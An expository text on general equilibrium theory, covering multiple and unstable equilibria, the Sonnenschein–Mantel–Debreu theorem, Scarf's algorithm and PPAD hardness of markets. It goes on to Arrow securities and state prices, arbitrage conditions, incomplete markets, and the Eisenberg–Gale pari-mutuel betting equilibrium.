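The economy that violated Wald's axiom in an earlier section has three equilibria. A owns 6 units of X and always consumes two of X with one of Y, while B owns 6 units of Y and always consumes one of X with two of Y. If Y costs 1 and X costs p, excess demand for X is

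6(p − 1) / ((2p + 1)(p + 2)).

This is zero at p = 1 and positive whenever p is above 1, so a price slightly above 1 rises further. It keeps rising relative to the price of Y until Y is free, which is also an equilibrium. By symmetry, there is another equilibrium in which X is free.

| Price of X | Price of Y | A consumes | B consumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | nothing | 3 of X, 6 of Y |
| ½ | ½ | 4 of X, 2 of Y | 2 of X, 4 of Y |
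| 1 | 0 | 6 of X, 3 of Y | nothing |

An economy can even have infinitely many equilibria. Suppose A owns six left gloves, B owns six right gloves, and both want only pairs. Whatever the prices, their incomes together buy exactly six pairs, so every price list is an equilibrium. But if A finds a seventh left glove, left gloves are in surplus whenever their price is positive. In the only equilibrium, left gloves are free and B gets all the pairs.

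In 1970 Debreu proved that infinite sets of equilibria are exceptional when demand is smooth. He held consumers' demand functions fixed and let their endowments vary. If demand grows without limit as any price approaches zero, the endowments that lead to infinitely many equilibria lie in a closed set of measure zero. Endowments chosen at random would therefore almost surely give a finite number of equilibria.

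An equilibrium solves n − 1 independent equations in n − 1 relative prices. If excess demand responds to every small change in relative prices, no other solution lies nearby. Debreu called an economy regular if this holds at all its equilibria, and he used a theorem by the mathematician Arthur Sard to show that the economy is regular for almost all endowments. With two goods, the graph of excess demand in an irregular economy touches zero without crossing it, and a slight shift of the graph removes the contact or turns it into two crossings. Egbert Dierker showed in 1972 that a regular economy has an odd number of equilibria. With two goods, excess demand for a good is positive when that good is nearly free and negative when the other good is nearly free, so the graph must cross zero an odd number of times.

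Debreu explains in his survey that economists settled for this result because requiring a single equilibrium had proved too restrictive. In a regular economy, a small error in measuring endowments moves each equilibrium only slightly, but the theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium will occur.

### The Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem

Hugo Sonnenschein asked in 1973 whether consumers' rationality implies anything about total demand beyond continuity and Walras's law. Rolf Mantel and Debreu proved in 1974 that it implies almost nothing else, so rational consumers need not produce well-behaved markets.

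In Debreu's version, z is any continuous function from n positive prices to n excess demands that satisfies Walras's law and does not change when all prices are multiplied by the same positive number. For every ε > 0, there is an exchange economy with n consumers whose total excess demand equals z(p) at every p in the price simplex with no price below ε. These consumers all have continuous, strictly convex preferences and want more of every good.

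The proof creates one consumer for each good. Scale prices so that their squares sum to 1, and let bᵢ(p) be the trade in which someone receives one unit of good i and gives up pᵢpⱼ units of each good j. The two sides of this trade are worth the same. By Walras's law,

z(p) = z₁(p)b₁(p) + … + zₙ(p)bₙ(p),

so the market behaves as if consumer i made zᵢ(p) times the trade bᵢ(p). A consumer who always makes a positive multiple of this trade obeys Wald's axiom, and Debreu constructed preferences that lead her to do so. Some of the zᵢ(p) are negative, but p₁b₁(p) + … + pₙbₙ(p) = 0, so adding θpᵢ to each multiple leaves the total unchanged. A large enough θ makes every multiple positive as long as no price is close to zero, and this is why the theorem needs ε.

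Scarf's example is therefore one of many. Under Samuelson's rule the function z determines how prices move, so a suitable set of rational consumers can make prices cycle or, with four or more goods, move chaotically. The set of equilibria can be almost as irregular. Some natural restrictions on consumers do little to prevent this. In 1986 Alan Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch showed that the result holds even if all consumers have the same preferences and each always receives a fixed share of total income, provided the shares differ.

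The theorem shows that we have to assume more than rationality to guarantee a unique or stable equilibrium, for instance that goods are gross substitutes. It does not undermine existence, which depends on how demand behaves when prices are close to zero. Nor is it evidence that real markets have multiple or unstable equilibria, because Debreu chose his consumers' preferences and endowments to produce the demand he needed. The theorem also concerns only total demand. Donald Brown and Rosa Matzkin showed in 1996 that if we can observe individual incomes as well as prices, some combinations are inconsistent with equilibrium.

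### Scarf's algorithm

Kakutani's theorem gives no method for finding a fixed point, and tâtonnement may never reach an equilibrium. In 1967 Scarf published an algorithm that always approximates one. Debreu describes a later version, due partly to Curtis Eaves, that can keep improving the approximation. With three goods, the price simplex is a triangle, and the algorithm works as follows.

1. Label every price list with the good that has the largest excess demand. On the edges, where some goods are free, use one of the free goods as the label, chosen so that the triangle's three corners have different labels and no edge has all three.
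2. Stack copies of the triangle on top of one another, with the sides of the second copy divided into two equal parts, those of the third into three, and so on. Fill the space between the layers with tetrahedra whose corners are grid points.
3. Start at the bottom triangle, which has all three labels, and enter the tetrahedron above it. Its fourth corner must repeat one of the labels, so exactly one other face has all three. Leave through that face.
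4. Do the same in the next tetrahedron, and continue until the path reaches a layer with a fine enough grid.

The path can't leave through the sides of the stack, because no side has all three labels. It can't return to a tetrahedron, because each has only two faces with all three labels and the path has already passed through both. Each layer contains finitely many tetrahedra, so the path has to climb. It ends at three price lists that are close together, each with a different good in greatest excess demand. By continuity, the three excess demands are nearly equal near these price lists. Their total value is zero, so they must all be close to zero.

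With ten goods, a grid that divides each edge into 100 parts has more than four trillion points. Debreu reports that the algorithm rarely needed more than 2,000 steps on such a grid and usually took less than 15 seconds on an IBM 370, a 1970s mainframe.

### PPAD

Computer scientists call a problem easy if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Scarf's algorithm is not guaranteed to run in polynomial time, because the path it follows may be extremely long. In the early 1990s Christos Papadimitriou defined PPAD, a class of problems that can all be solved by following a path of this kind.

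The model problem for the class is End of the Line. One small circuit computes a successor for each of the 2ⁿ strings of n zeros and ones, and another computes a predecessor. A string x is linked to a string y if the first circuit gives y as the successor of x and the second gives x as the predecessor of y. Every string then has at most one link in each direction, so the strings form separate lines and loops. The string of all zeros begins a line, which must end somewhere, and the task is to find that end or either end of any other line. Following the line from its beginning always works, but it can take about 2ⁿ steps. In Scarf's algorithm, the fully labelled faces correspond to the strings.

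PPAD is the class of search problems that can be efficiently translated into End of the Line. A problem is PPAD-hard if End of the Line can be efficiently translated into it, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD. No one has proved that PPAD-complete problems lack polynomial-time algorithms, but *Smooth Nash Equilibria* (2023) notes that they have none under standard kinds of cryptographic assumptions.

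### Which markets are hard

The first hardness results for markets were derived from a result about games. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved that finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete. *Settling the Complexity of Arrow-Debreu Equilibria in Markets with Additively Separable Utilities* (2009) recounts that, because such games had already been translated into markets, this proof implied that finding an equilibrium is also PPAD-hard in exchange economies where consumers want goods in fixed proportions, as Scarf's consumers do.

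The answer can change if incomes don't depend on prices. In a Fisher market, buyers spend fixed budgets of money on a fixed supply of goods. Chen and Teng (2009), in *Spending is not Easier than Trading*, point out that fixed proportions are easy there, but prove that Fisher markets are PPAD-complete under SPLC utility. Under SPLC utility, a bundle's utility is the sum of the utilities of its goods, and the graph of each good's utility against its quantity consists of straight pieces that get flatter.

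Another common family is CES utility, (a₁x₁^ρ + … + aₙxₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ), which is linear when ρ = 1 and approaches fixed proportions as ρ goes to −∞. Chen, Paparas and Yannakakis showed in *The Complexity of Non-Monotone Markets* (2012) that computing an approximate equilibrium in exchange markets with CES utilities is PPAD-complete for any constant ρ below −1.

| Utility | Fisher market | Exchange market |
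|---|---|---|
| Linear | easy | easy |
| Any that makes goods gross substitutes | easy | easy |
| CES with ρ below −1 | easy | PPAD-complete |
| Fixed proportions | easy | PPAD-hard |
| SPLC | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete |

Equilibrium is easy to compute under gross substitutes for the same reason that it is stable. At any non-equilibrium prices p, excess demand z(p) satisfies p* · z(p) > 0, where p* is the equilibrium price vector, while p · z(p) = 0. The plane through p perpendicular to z(p) therefore shows which side p* is on, and an algorithm can discard the prices on the other side and repeat the test at a new p. Equilibrium is also easy to compute in Fisher markets with linear, CES or fixed-proportions utility, because it maximises a single concave function, derived in a later section. SPLC markets also become easy if the number of goods is fixed.

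In *Constant Inapproximability for Fisher Markets*, Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues (2026) showed that even a rough answer can be hard to find in SPLC markets. For any fixed fraction below 1/11, it is PPAD-complete to find prices at which demand for every good differs from its supply by at most that fraction of the supply. The same bound holds for exchange markets. Until this result, it seemed possible that rough answers would be easy to find even in the hard markets. The proof builds a market that works as a logic circuit. Each variable is a good, a high price stands for 1 and a low price for 0, and a pair of buyers acts as a gate by making one good's price depend on another's.

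Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles*, raised the threshold to 1/9, even when all buyers have equal budgets. They also relaxed the other half of the definition by letting each buyer receive a bundle that is only nearly the best she can afford. Prices at which everyone gets at least half of her highest possible utility are easy to find. But getting everyone within some small constant fraction of her best is PPAD-hard if the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture is true. The conjecture is that approximately satisfying even most of the gates of a certain kind of circuit is PPAD-hard. They also proved a converse, that hardness for a broad class of such markets would imply the conjecture. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture by one of its internal models. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists the proof as "A quasilinear PCP theorem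 for PPAD". If it is correct, the hardness of finding nearly best bundles no longer depends on a conjecture. But the manuscripts in the collection are at different stages of verification, and *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026), which studies a related kind of market, still treats the conjecture as a hypothesis.

The computer scientist Kamal Jain has argued that if a laptop can't compute an equilibrium, a market can't reach it either. His argument would be a serious objection to using equilibrium to predict prices if typical markets were hard to solve, but PPAD-hardness concerns the worst cases, such as markets built to imitate circuits. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) cautions that market problems need not be hard in practice, and Scarf's algorithm was fast on thousands of examples.

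### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that solving the logic problem 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0. The market results above don't depend on the hypothesis, because a proof of PPAD-hardness only translates one problem into another.

Some lower bounds for games assume a related hypothesis, ETH for PPAD. *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?* (2015) introduced it, conjecturing that End of the Line takes 2ⁿ steps on inputs of size n, up to a factor of some power of log n in the exponent. *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (2016) uses the hypothesis to show that finding an approximate equilibrium of a game with n moves per player takes about n^(log n) steps, roughly what the best known algorithm needs.

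The new algorithms for 3-SAT reduce the exponent only by factors of this size. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore conclude in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* that the algorithms "do not directly contradict" ETH for PPAD, so the lower bounds can still rely on that assumption. This argument doesn't cover the stricter form of the assumption in *Smooth Nash Equilibria*, which makes no allowance for such factors.

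The case for the hypothesis has become somewhat weaker, though. It rested partly on an analogy with the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which is now known to be false. It also rested on lower bounds for algorithms that can run the circuits but not inspect them, and those bounds still hold. Even before ETH was refuted, *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) called the plausibility of ETH for PPAD "far from clear".

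### One market, several probabilities

Multiple equilibria are a problem if we want to read prices as beliefs. Suppose X and Y in the example with three equilibria are claims, where X pays if it rains tomorrow and Y pays if it doesn't. The price of X could then be 0, ½ or 1, even though the same two people hold the same beliefs in each case. A market can define a single group probability only if its equilibrium is unique. The equilibrium is unique, for example, if every trader maximises the expected logarithm of her wealth and owns some of each claim, because the claims are then gross substitutes.

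## Claims on events as goods, from 1953

Arrow and Debreu count wheat in May and wheat in June as two goods. In a paper he read in Paris in May 1952 and published in French the next year, Arrow extended this treatment to uncertainty. A state of the world is a complete description of everything that is now uncertain, and the same good delivered in two states counts as two goods. In Geanakoplos's example, an apple in New York is a different good depending on how much snow falls in Paris.

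With C goods and S states there are SC claims, each a promise to deliver one unit of one good in one state. People trade these claims before anyone knows the state, and afterwards they only make and take deliveries. Each claim has a price, each person has a budget, and a competitive equilibrium is defined as before, so the existence theorem applies to claims without a new proof. Debreu took up the idea in the last chapter of *Theory of Value* (1959). His essay *Economics under uncertainty*, reprinted in 1983, points out that the resulting theory makes no reference to probability. A consumer ranks bundles of claims, and her beliefs affect the market only through that ranking.

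The assumptions of the theorem are now more demanding, however. Under Assumption IV.a, everyone must own some of every good in every state, which excludes a farmer whose whole crop fails in a drought. Convex preferences now imply risk aversion, as Arrow showed in *The Role of Securities in the Optimal Allocation of Risk-bearing* (1964), the English version of the paper. Suppose someone thinks two states are equally likely and prefers a coin toss between bundles a and b to getting their average for certain. She is indifferent between "a in state 1, b in state 2" and the reverse. The midpoint of these two plans gives her the average bundle in both states, which she likes less than either plan, so her preferences aren't convex. The consumer with utility x² + y² in an earlier section has such preferences if x and y are dollars in two equally likely states.

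### Fewer markets

People don't trade claims on particular goods in particular states, such as bread in a drought, and Arrow showed that they don't need to. They can trade what are now called Arrow securities, each of which pays money in one state, and then buy goods in ordinary markets once the state is known. With 10 goods and 5 states, a full set of claims needs 50 markets, but Arrow's scheme needs only 15, with 5 for securities at the start and 10 for goods later. In general, with C goods and S states, it needs S + C markets instead of SC.

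If qₛ is the price of the security for state s, and pₛ꜀ is the price that good c will have if state s occurs, then a claim to one unit of good c in state s costs qₛpₛ꜀ to reproduce. For example, if a drought security costs 20 cents and a loaf will cost $3 in a drought, three securities costing 60 cents will pay for one loaf in a drought. A consumer can afford the same bundles of claims in the 15 markets as in the 50, so the equilibria are the same. A set of one security for each state pays one dollar whatever happens. Ignoring interest, the set must therefore cost one dollar, so state prices sum to 1.

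The scheme requires fewer markets, but consumers still have to know all 50 later prices. For example, to decide how many drought securities to buy, a consumer has to know what bread will cost in a drought. Magill and Shafer (1991), in *Incomplete Markets*, note that traders in such an equilibrium may disagree about the probabilities of the states but must all foresee the same correct prices in each.

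### What a state price measures

Let money now be the only good, and consider a trader who gives state s the probability πₛ and will have wealth wₛ in it. Her marginal utility u′(wₛ) is the extra utility per dollar from a little more wealth in that state. A dollar spent on the security for state s buys 1/qₛ units, which raises her expected utility at the rate πₛu′(wₛ)/qₛ. If this rate were higher for one state than for another, she would sell some of the second security and buy more of the first. When she has no further trade to make, the rate is therefore the same number λ in every state:

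πₛu′(wₛ) = λqₛ.

Adding up over all states gives λ = π₁u′(w₁) + … + π_S u′(w_S), because the prices sum to 1. So

qₛ = πₛu′(wₛ) / (π₁u′(w₁) + … + π_S u′(w_S)).

A state price is thus a probability multiplied by the marginal utility of money in that state, and rescaled. Nau and McCardle stress in *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium* (1991) that once the market clears, this rescaled product is the same for every trader, even if their beliefs differ. Suppose two traders have logarithmic utility, so u′(w) = 1/w. The first thinks rain has probability 0.5 and will have $100 whether or not it rains. The second thinks rain has probability 0.6 and will have $150 if it rains and $100 if it doesn't. The first trader's products are both 0.5/100, and the second's are 0.6/150 and 0.4/100, which are also equal, so both traders value a rain security at 50 cents.

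Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler called this agreement "startling and unreasonable", since it hides what each trader believes. Nau and McCardle are less troubled, because the product is enough to describe how a trader behaves in the market. That is a fair answer for an economist studying trade, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know the probability of rain.

The price equals the probability in a few special cases. In one, traders share a belief and are risk-neutral, so u′ is constant. In another, which Tamuz works out for two risk-averse traders, they share a belief and their total wealth is the same in both states. If one trader were richer in state 1 than in state 2, the other would be poorer in state 1 than in state 2. The first would then value a claim on state 1 at less than its probability and the second at more, but both face the same price. So each must have equal wealth in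 the two states, and u′ cancels from the formula.

Risks that concern only one person come close to this case. A fire can ruin one household but hardly change the wealth of a large town. Malinvaud (1973), in *Markets for an Exchange Economy with Individual Risks*, studied when the price of a good to be delivered only if such an event happens approaches the good's ordinary price times the event's probability.

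### An even chance at a price of two thirds

Suppose two farmers with logarithmic utility agree that a wet year and a dry year are equally likely. The first farmer's crop will be worth $160 in a wet year and $20 in a dry one. The second farmer's will be worth $40 in a wet year and $80 in a dry one. Together they will have $200 in a wet year but only $100 in a dry one.

In equilibrium the wet security costs ⅓ and the dry one ⅔. The first farmer sells 60 wet securities for $20 and spends the money on 30 dry ones. Each farmer then has $100 in a wet year and $50 in a dry year, since trading securities shares the loss from a drought without reducing it. A dollar is worth twice as much to them in the dry year, so the dry security costs twice as much, although both farmers think the two years equally likely.

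The size of the gap depends on how much total wealth varies and on how risk-averse people are. The table gives the price of the dry security when both farmers have the same utility function, still think wet and dry years equally likely, and have $200 between them in a wet year.

| Total wealth in a dry year | u(w) = w | u(w) = log w | u(w) = −1/w |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $100 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
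| $50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

By the same reasoning, the price of a claim on a recession is likely to overstate the probability of a recession, while the price of a claim on a local football match should have little of this distortion.

### Selling without limit

The existence proof requires each person's choices to be bounded below. This holds if traders can sell only what they own, but in securities markets people also sell short, which means selling claims they don't have and promising to pay later. If nothing limits these promises, there may be no equilibrium. Suppose one risk-neutral trader thinks the probability of rain is 0.6 and another thinks it is 0.4. At any price below 0.6, the first wants to buy unlimited rain securities and pay for them by selling dry ones. At any price above 0.4, the second wants to do the opposite. Every price falls in at least one of these ranges, so no price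 clears the market.

Risk aversion can keep the bets finite. Suppose instead that both traders have the utility function −e^(−w/100), where w is wealth in dollars, and that each has the same wealth in both states before trade. If the first trader thinks the probability of rain is 0.6 and the second thinks it is 0.4, the equilibrium price is ½, and the first exchanges about 20 dry securities for 20 rain securities. If their probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, she exchanges about 230. If one is certain of rain and the other is certain of dry weather, the bets have no limit, because each is willing to promise any sum in a state she thinks impossible.

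Several economists found conditions that rule out such cases, based on the trades that a trader would accept at any scale. Hart (1974), in *On the Existence of Equilibrium in a Securities Model*, in effect required that traders can make a set of such trades with one another only if each would be equally willing to reverse her part. Werner (1987), in *Arbitrage and the Existence of Competitive Equilibrium*, put the condition in terms of prices. A price list admits no arbitrage for a trader if every trade of this kind that she actually desires costs her something. If one price list admits no arbitrage for any trader, an equilibrium exists. According to *The geometry of arbitrage and the existence of competitive equilibrium*, the two conditions are equivalent under very mild assumptions.

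It is easiest to see why they work when nobody is wholly indifferent to any trade. Suppose there were sets of trades that sum to zero, leave nobody worse off and grow without limit. Dividing each set by its largest entry gives, in the limit, trades, not all zero, that each trader would accept on any scale. At Werner's common prices, each nonzero one of these trades has a positive cost, so their total cost is positive. But they sum to zero, so their total cost is also zero, which is a contradiction. Trades that sum to zero and leave nobody worse off are therefore bounded, and a large cube can enclose them, as in the 1954 proof.

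How closely traders' beliefs must agree to satisfy the no-arbitrage condition depends on their attitudes to risk. A risk-neutral trader accepts any trade with a positive expected value, on any scale, so the only prices that admit no arbitrage for her are proportional to her own probabilities. Risk-neutral traders must therefore agree exactly on the probabilities. Traders with the utility function −e^(−w/100) need only agree on which states are possible. In 1983 Peter Hammond proposed a condition that requires only that traders' expectations overlap, but *On equilibrium in Hart's securities exchange model* (1987) gives an example where the two conditions differ because traders are not risk-averse enough.

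Chichilnisky (1999), in *A Unified Perspective on Resource Allocation*, sought a condition that is both necessary and sufficient for equilibrium to exist, with or without short sales. For each trader, she defines the set of price lists at which every trade that would keep raising the trader's utility has a positive cost. Her condition, limited arbitrage, is that at least one price list belongs to every trader's set. When short sales are impossible, she adjusts the definition to handle people with no income, the problem Assumption IV.a was meant to prevent.

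Her definition of these trades drew published counterexamples, including one in *Arbitrage and global cones*. The general idea is better supported. *No-arbitrage and Equilibrium in Finite Dimension* proves that if utility functions are concave, strictly increasing and unbounded above, an equilibrium exists if and only if all traders share a price list that is no-arbitrage in a slightly weaker sense than Werner's.

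### Missing securities

Arrow's scheme needs a security for every state, or a set of assets that traders can combine to the same effect. Economists call such a market complete. Actual markets offer far fewer assets than there are states. In 1972 Roy Radner proved that an equilibrium exists in an incomplete market too, but his proof required a fixed limit on how much of each asset anyone could trade.

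*On the Optimality of Equilibrium when the Market Structure is Incomplete* (Hart, 1975) gives an example in which there is no equilibrium without this limit. Magill and Shafer give a version with two goods and two states, presented here with simple numbers. In state 1, A owns three apples and three loaves and B owns one of each. In state 2, their holdings are reversed. Both think the states equally likely and have logarithmic utility, but A spends two thirds of her income on apples and B spends one third. Before the state is known, they can trade two assets: a promise to deliver an apple and a promise to deliver a loaf, whichever state occurs.

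If A and B can use the two assets to move income between the states, they insure each other fully. They then have equal incomes in both states, and an apple costs the same as a loaf in each. But at those prices the two assets are worth the same in each state, so trading one for the other moves no income. Now suppose A and B can't move income. An apple then costs 1.4 loaves in state 1, where A is richer, and about 0.71 loaves in state 2. At these prices the assets differ in value, so A and B can move income by trading them. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so there is no equilibrium.

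A small change in endowments can make apples slightly more expensive in one state than in the other, and an equilibrium then exists. But if apples cost 1 loaf in state 1 and 1.01 in state 2, shifting the value of two loaves from one state to the other requires trading promises of about 400 apples against promises of about 402 loaves, in an economy with about four of each. As the price difference shrinks to zero, these trades grow without bound. Radner's limit on trades gives Hart's economy an equilibrium, but only because, however high the limit is, it stops someone from trading as much as she would like.

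Hart's case is exceptional, since Darrell Duffie and Wayne Shafer proved in 1985 that an equilibrium exists for almost all combinations of endowments and asset payoffs. As Magill and Shafer explain, the difficulty is that the set of income transfers the assets allow can suddenly lose a dimension, which happens when apples and loaves cost the same. Duffie and Shafer therefore look for prices together with a set L of transfers that always has as many dimensions as there are assets, and require only that the transfers the assets allow lie inside L. In Hart's example L is the whole plane, and the solution is full insurance. But the assets reach only a line in that plane, so this solution isn't a true equilibrium.

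Kakutani's theorem can't be used to prove that such a solution exists, because the possible sets L don't form a convex set. With one asset and two states, they are the lines through a point, and a quarter turn leaves none of them fixed. Duffie and Shafer instead found one economy with exactly one solution and showed that the number of solutions is odd for almost every economy. From this they deduced that every economy has a solution. They then proved that, for almost all endowments and payoffs, the assets allow every transfer in L, so the solution is a true equilibrium.

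The theorem assumes smooth, strictly convex preferences. *Robust nonexistence of equilibrium with incomplete markets* (2003) drops strict convexity and constructs an economy that still has no equilibrium after any small change in endowments. Hart's difficulty also depends on assets that pay in goods. *Competitive Equilibrium with Incomplete Financial Markets* (Cass 2006, written in 1984) deals with existence for assets that pay fixed sums of money. Changes in the prices of goods can't make the payoffs of these assets identical.

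Even when an equilibrium exists, an incomplete market doesn't determine every state price. Tamuz proves that if no arbitrage is possible, there are positive state prices that account for the price of every asset, but that they are unique only in a complete market. Suppose three candidates are standing for election and the only assets are a sure dollar and a security, priced at 50 cents, that pays a dollar if the first candidate wins. The state prices for the other two candidates' victories must add up to 50 cents, but any split is possible. A dollar paid if the second candidate wins may be worth 10 cents to one trader and 40 to another, and they can't trade on the difference. Magill and Shafer show that traders' valuations differ in this way in almost all incomplete markets.

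## The betting pool as an equilibrium: Eisenberg and Gale, 1959

David Gale, who had published the shorter existence proof in 1955, then worked with Edmund Eisenberg on using equilibrium to combine beliefs. Their 1959 paper, *Consensus of Subjective Probabilities*, starts from pari-mutuel betting, in which all stakes on a race go into one pot and the people who backed the winner share it in proportion to their stakes. The final odds are in some sense a consensus of the bettors' own odds, weighted by how much each bets. Eisenberg and Gale stated the properties such a consensus must have and proved that exactly one set of odds has them. This appears to be the first use of an equilibrium theorem to define a group's probability for an event.

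### Budgets, beliefs and stakes

There are m bettors and n horses. Bettor i bets her whole budget bᵢ and gives horse j the probability πᵢⱼ. The unit of money is the whole pot, so the budgets sum to 1. Bettors are risk-neutral, and each horse gets a positive probability from at least one bettor.

Tamuz describes the pool as a market in tickets. A ticket for horse j costs qⱼ and pays 1 if that horse wins, so it is an Arrow security and qⱼ is a state price. If xᵢⱼ is the number of tickets for horse j that bettor i holds, an equilibrium has to satisfy three conditions:

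- q₁xᵢ₁ + … + qₙxᵢₙ = bᵢ for each bettor: she stakes her whole budget.
- xᵢⱼ > 0 only if πᵢⱼ/qⱼ is the highest of the ratios πᵢ₁/q₁, …, πᵢₙ/qₙ: she backs only the horses with the highest expected return per dollar.
- x₁ⱼ + … + xₘⱼ = 1 for each horse: whichever horse wins, its tickets pay out the whole pot.

The stakes on horse j add up to qⱼ(x₁ⱼ + … + xₘⱼ) = qⱼ, so each horse's price equals its share of the pot. Racetracks usually keep a percentage of the pot, but this lowers all expected returns in the same proportion, so it doesn't change which horse looks best to any bettor.

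The stakes and the prices depend on each other, so it isn't obvious that an equilibrium exists. Arrow and Debreu's theorem covers this case because a budget of bᵢ in cash is worth the same as bᵢ tickets for every horse, so each bettor in effect owns some of every good. Nobody can lose more than her budget, so the unlimited bets that ruled out an equilibrium in the previous section can't arise. Eisenberg and Gale gave a more elementary proof that also provides a way to calculate the prices.

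### Maximising a sum of logarithms

Bettor i's expected winnings are uᵢ = πᵢ₁xᵢ₁ + … + πᵢₙxᵢₙ. Eisenberg and Gale look for the tickets that maximise

Φ = b₁ log u₁ + … + bₘ log uₘ,

subject only to xᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and to the third condition above. This is a convex programme, meaning that it maximises a concave function over a convex set. It mentions neither prices nor the requirement that bettors keep to their budgets.

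Φ is the logarithm of the product of the terms uᵢ^bᵢ. This product is continuous on the set of possible ticket allocations, which is closed and bounded, so it has a maximum. At the maximum every uᵢ is positive, because the product would be zero if any uᵢ were zero, and dividing all the tickets equally makes it positive.

Giving bettor i slightly more of ticket j raises Φ at the rate bᵢπᵢⱼ/uᵢ. Let qⱼ be the highest of these rates among all bettors. Anyone who holds ticket j must have this highest rate, because otherwise moving some of her tickets to a bettor with a higher rate would increase Φ. So

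bᵢπᵢⱼ/uᵢ ≤ qⱼ, with equality if xᵢⱼ > 0.

The numbers qⱼ are the equilibrium prices. They are positive, since somebody gives each horse a positive probability. Rearranging the inequality gives πᵢⱼ/qⱼ ≤ uᵢ/bᵢ, with equality for every horse that bettor i backs, so she backs only horses with her highest expected return. To check her budget, multiply the equality by xᵢⱼ and add up over the horses:

q₁xᵢ₁ + … + qₙxᵢₙ = bᵢ(πᵢ₁xᵢ₁ + … + πᵢₙxᵢₙ)/uᵢ = bᵢ.

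She spends exactly her budget, although no constraint in the programme requires it. Tamuz attributes this to the form of Φ. The weights in a sum of logarithms fix the shares of spending, as they did for the consumers of apples and bread. In Φ the bettors' expected winnings take the place of the goods, so a fraction bᵢ of the pot is spent on bettor i's tickets.

This proof uses only the fact that a continuous function on a closed and bounded set has a maximum, so it needs no fixed-point theorem. It works because a set of tickets, one on each horse, costs 1 at any prices, so a bettor's income doesn't depend on prices. In most exchange economies incomes do change with prices, and the logarithms then have no fixed weights. The pool is a Fisher market with linear utility, one of the cases an earlier section listed as easy to compute.

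Finding the equilibrium by hand can still be tedious. In *Obtaining Consensus Probability Distributions and the Pari-Mutual Method*, Pats and Picur (1975) worked out an example with three horses and three bettors with equal budgets, taken here as $60 each. The equilibrium prices are ½, ⅓ and ⅙.

| Bettor | Probabilities for horses 1, 2, 3 | Expected return per dollar | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½, ½, 0 | 1, 1.5, 0 | $60 on horse 2 |
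| 2 | ¾, ⅛, ⅛ | 1.5, 0.375, 0.75 | $60 on horse 1 |
| 3 | ⅗, ⅕, ⅕ | 1.2, 0.6, 1.2 | $30 on horse 1, $30 on horse 3 |

They had to compare nine cases, each with its own subcases, to find the maximum. So they also wrote a computer simulation of a betting market in which bettors place small bets over many rounds. Its results matched the exact solution in every example they tried, with up to four bettors and four horses.

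### Why the prices are unique

Equilibrium stakes may not be unique. If two bettors with equal budgets both think two horses are equally likely to win, each can split her money evenly, or each can back a different horse. The prices are ½ either way.

To prove that prices are always unique, suppose that q and q′ are both equilibrium price lists, and let rⱼ = q′ⱼ/qⱼ. Take any bettor i, a horse j that she backs at q and a horse k that she backs at q′. Since she makes the best choice each time,

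πᵢⱼ/qⱼ ≥ πᵢₖ/qₖ and πᵢₖ/q′ₖ ≥ πᵢⱼ/q′ⱼ.

Multiplying the two inequalities and cancelling the probabilities gives rₖ ≤ rⱼ. So the horses she backs at q′ are ones whose prices have risen by no more, in proportion, than the prices of the horses she backs at q. If we weight each r by the money she stakes, her total at q′ is therefore no greater than her total at q. The stakes on each horse add up to its price, so summing over all bettors gives

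q′₁r₁ + … + q′ₙrₙ ≤ q₁r₁ + … + qₙrₙ = q′₁ + … + q′ₙ = 1.

Both price lists sum to 1, so expanding the squares shows that

(q′₁ − q₁)²/q₁ + … + (q′ₙ − qₙ)²/qₙ = (q′₁r₁ + … + q′ₙrₙ) − 1 ≤ 0.

A sum of squares can't be negative, so every term is zero and q′ = q. The pool therefore has only one set of equilibrium prices for given beliefs and budgets, unlike the market for rain claims in an earlier section, where the same beliefs were compatible with three different prices.

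### The bettor who dictates the price

A unique price need not be a sensible summary of what people believe. Suppose A and B each have $50 to bet on whether an event will happen. A gives it a probability of 0.6 and B gives it 0.9. Let q be the price of a yes ticket, so a no ticket costs 1 − q.

- If q is below 0.6, both bet everything on yes. Yes then has the whole pot, so its price should be 1.
- If q is above 0.6 but below 0.9, A bets on no and B bets on yes. Each side has half the pot, so the price should be 0.5.
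- If q is 0.9 or more, A bets on no, so yes has at most half the pot and its price should be 0.5 or less.
- If q is exactly 0.6, A expects the same return from both bets. B puts $50 on yes. If A puts $10 on yes and $40 on no, yes has $60 of the $100, as it should.

The pool price is therefore 0.60, A's probability, and it would still be 0.60 if B's probability were 0.61 or 0.99. Whenever two bettors with equal budgets favour the same outcome, its price equals the probability given by the bettor who is closer to ½. If they favour different outcomes, the price is ½, however sure either of them is.

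Eisenberg and Gale called such results pathological. In *Representing Aggregate Belief through the Competitive Equilibrium of a Securities Market* (1997), Pennock and Wellman blame them on the arbitrary budgets. If the two opinions stay the same, the price varies with B's share of the money as follows.

| B's share of the money | Pool price | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.60 | A dictates the price |
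| 50% | 0.60 | A dictates the price |
| 75% | 0.75 | the price equals B's share |
| 85% | 0.85 | the price equals B's share |
| 95% | 0.90 | B dictates the price |

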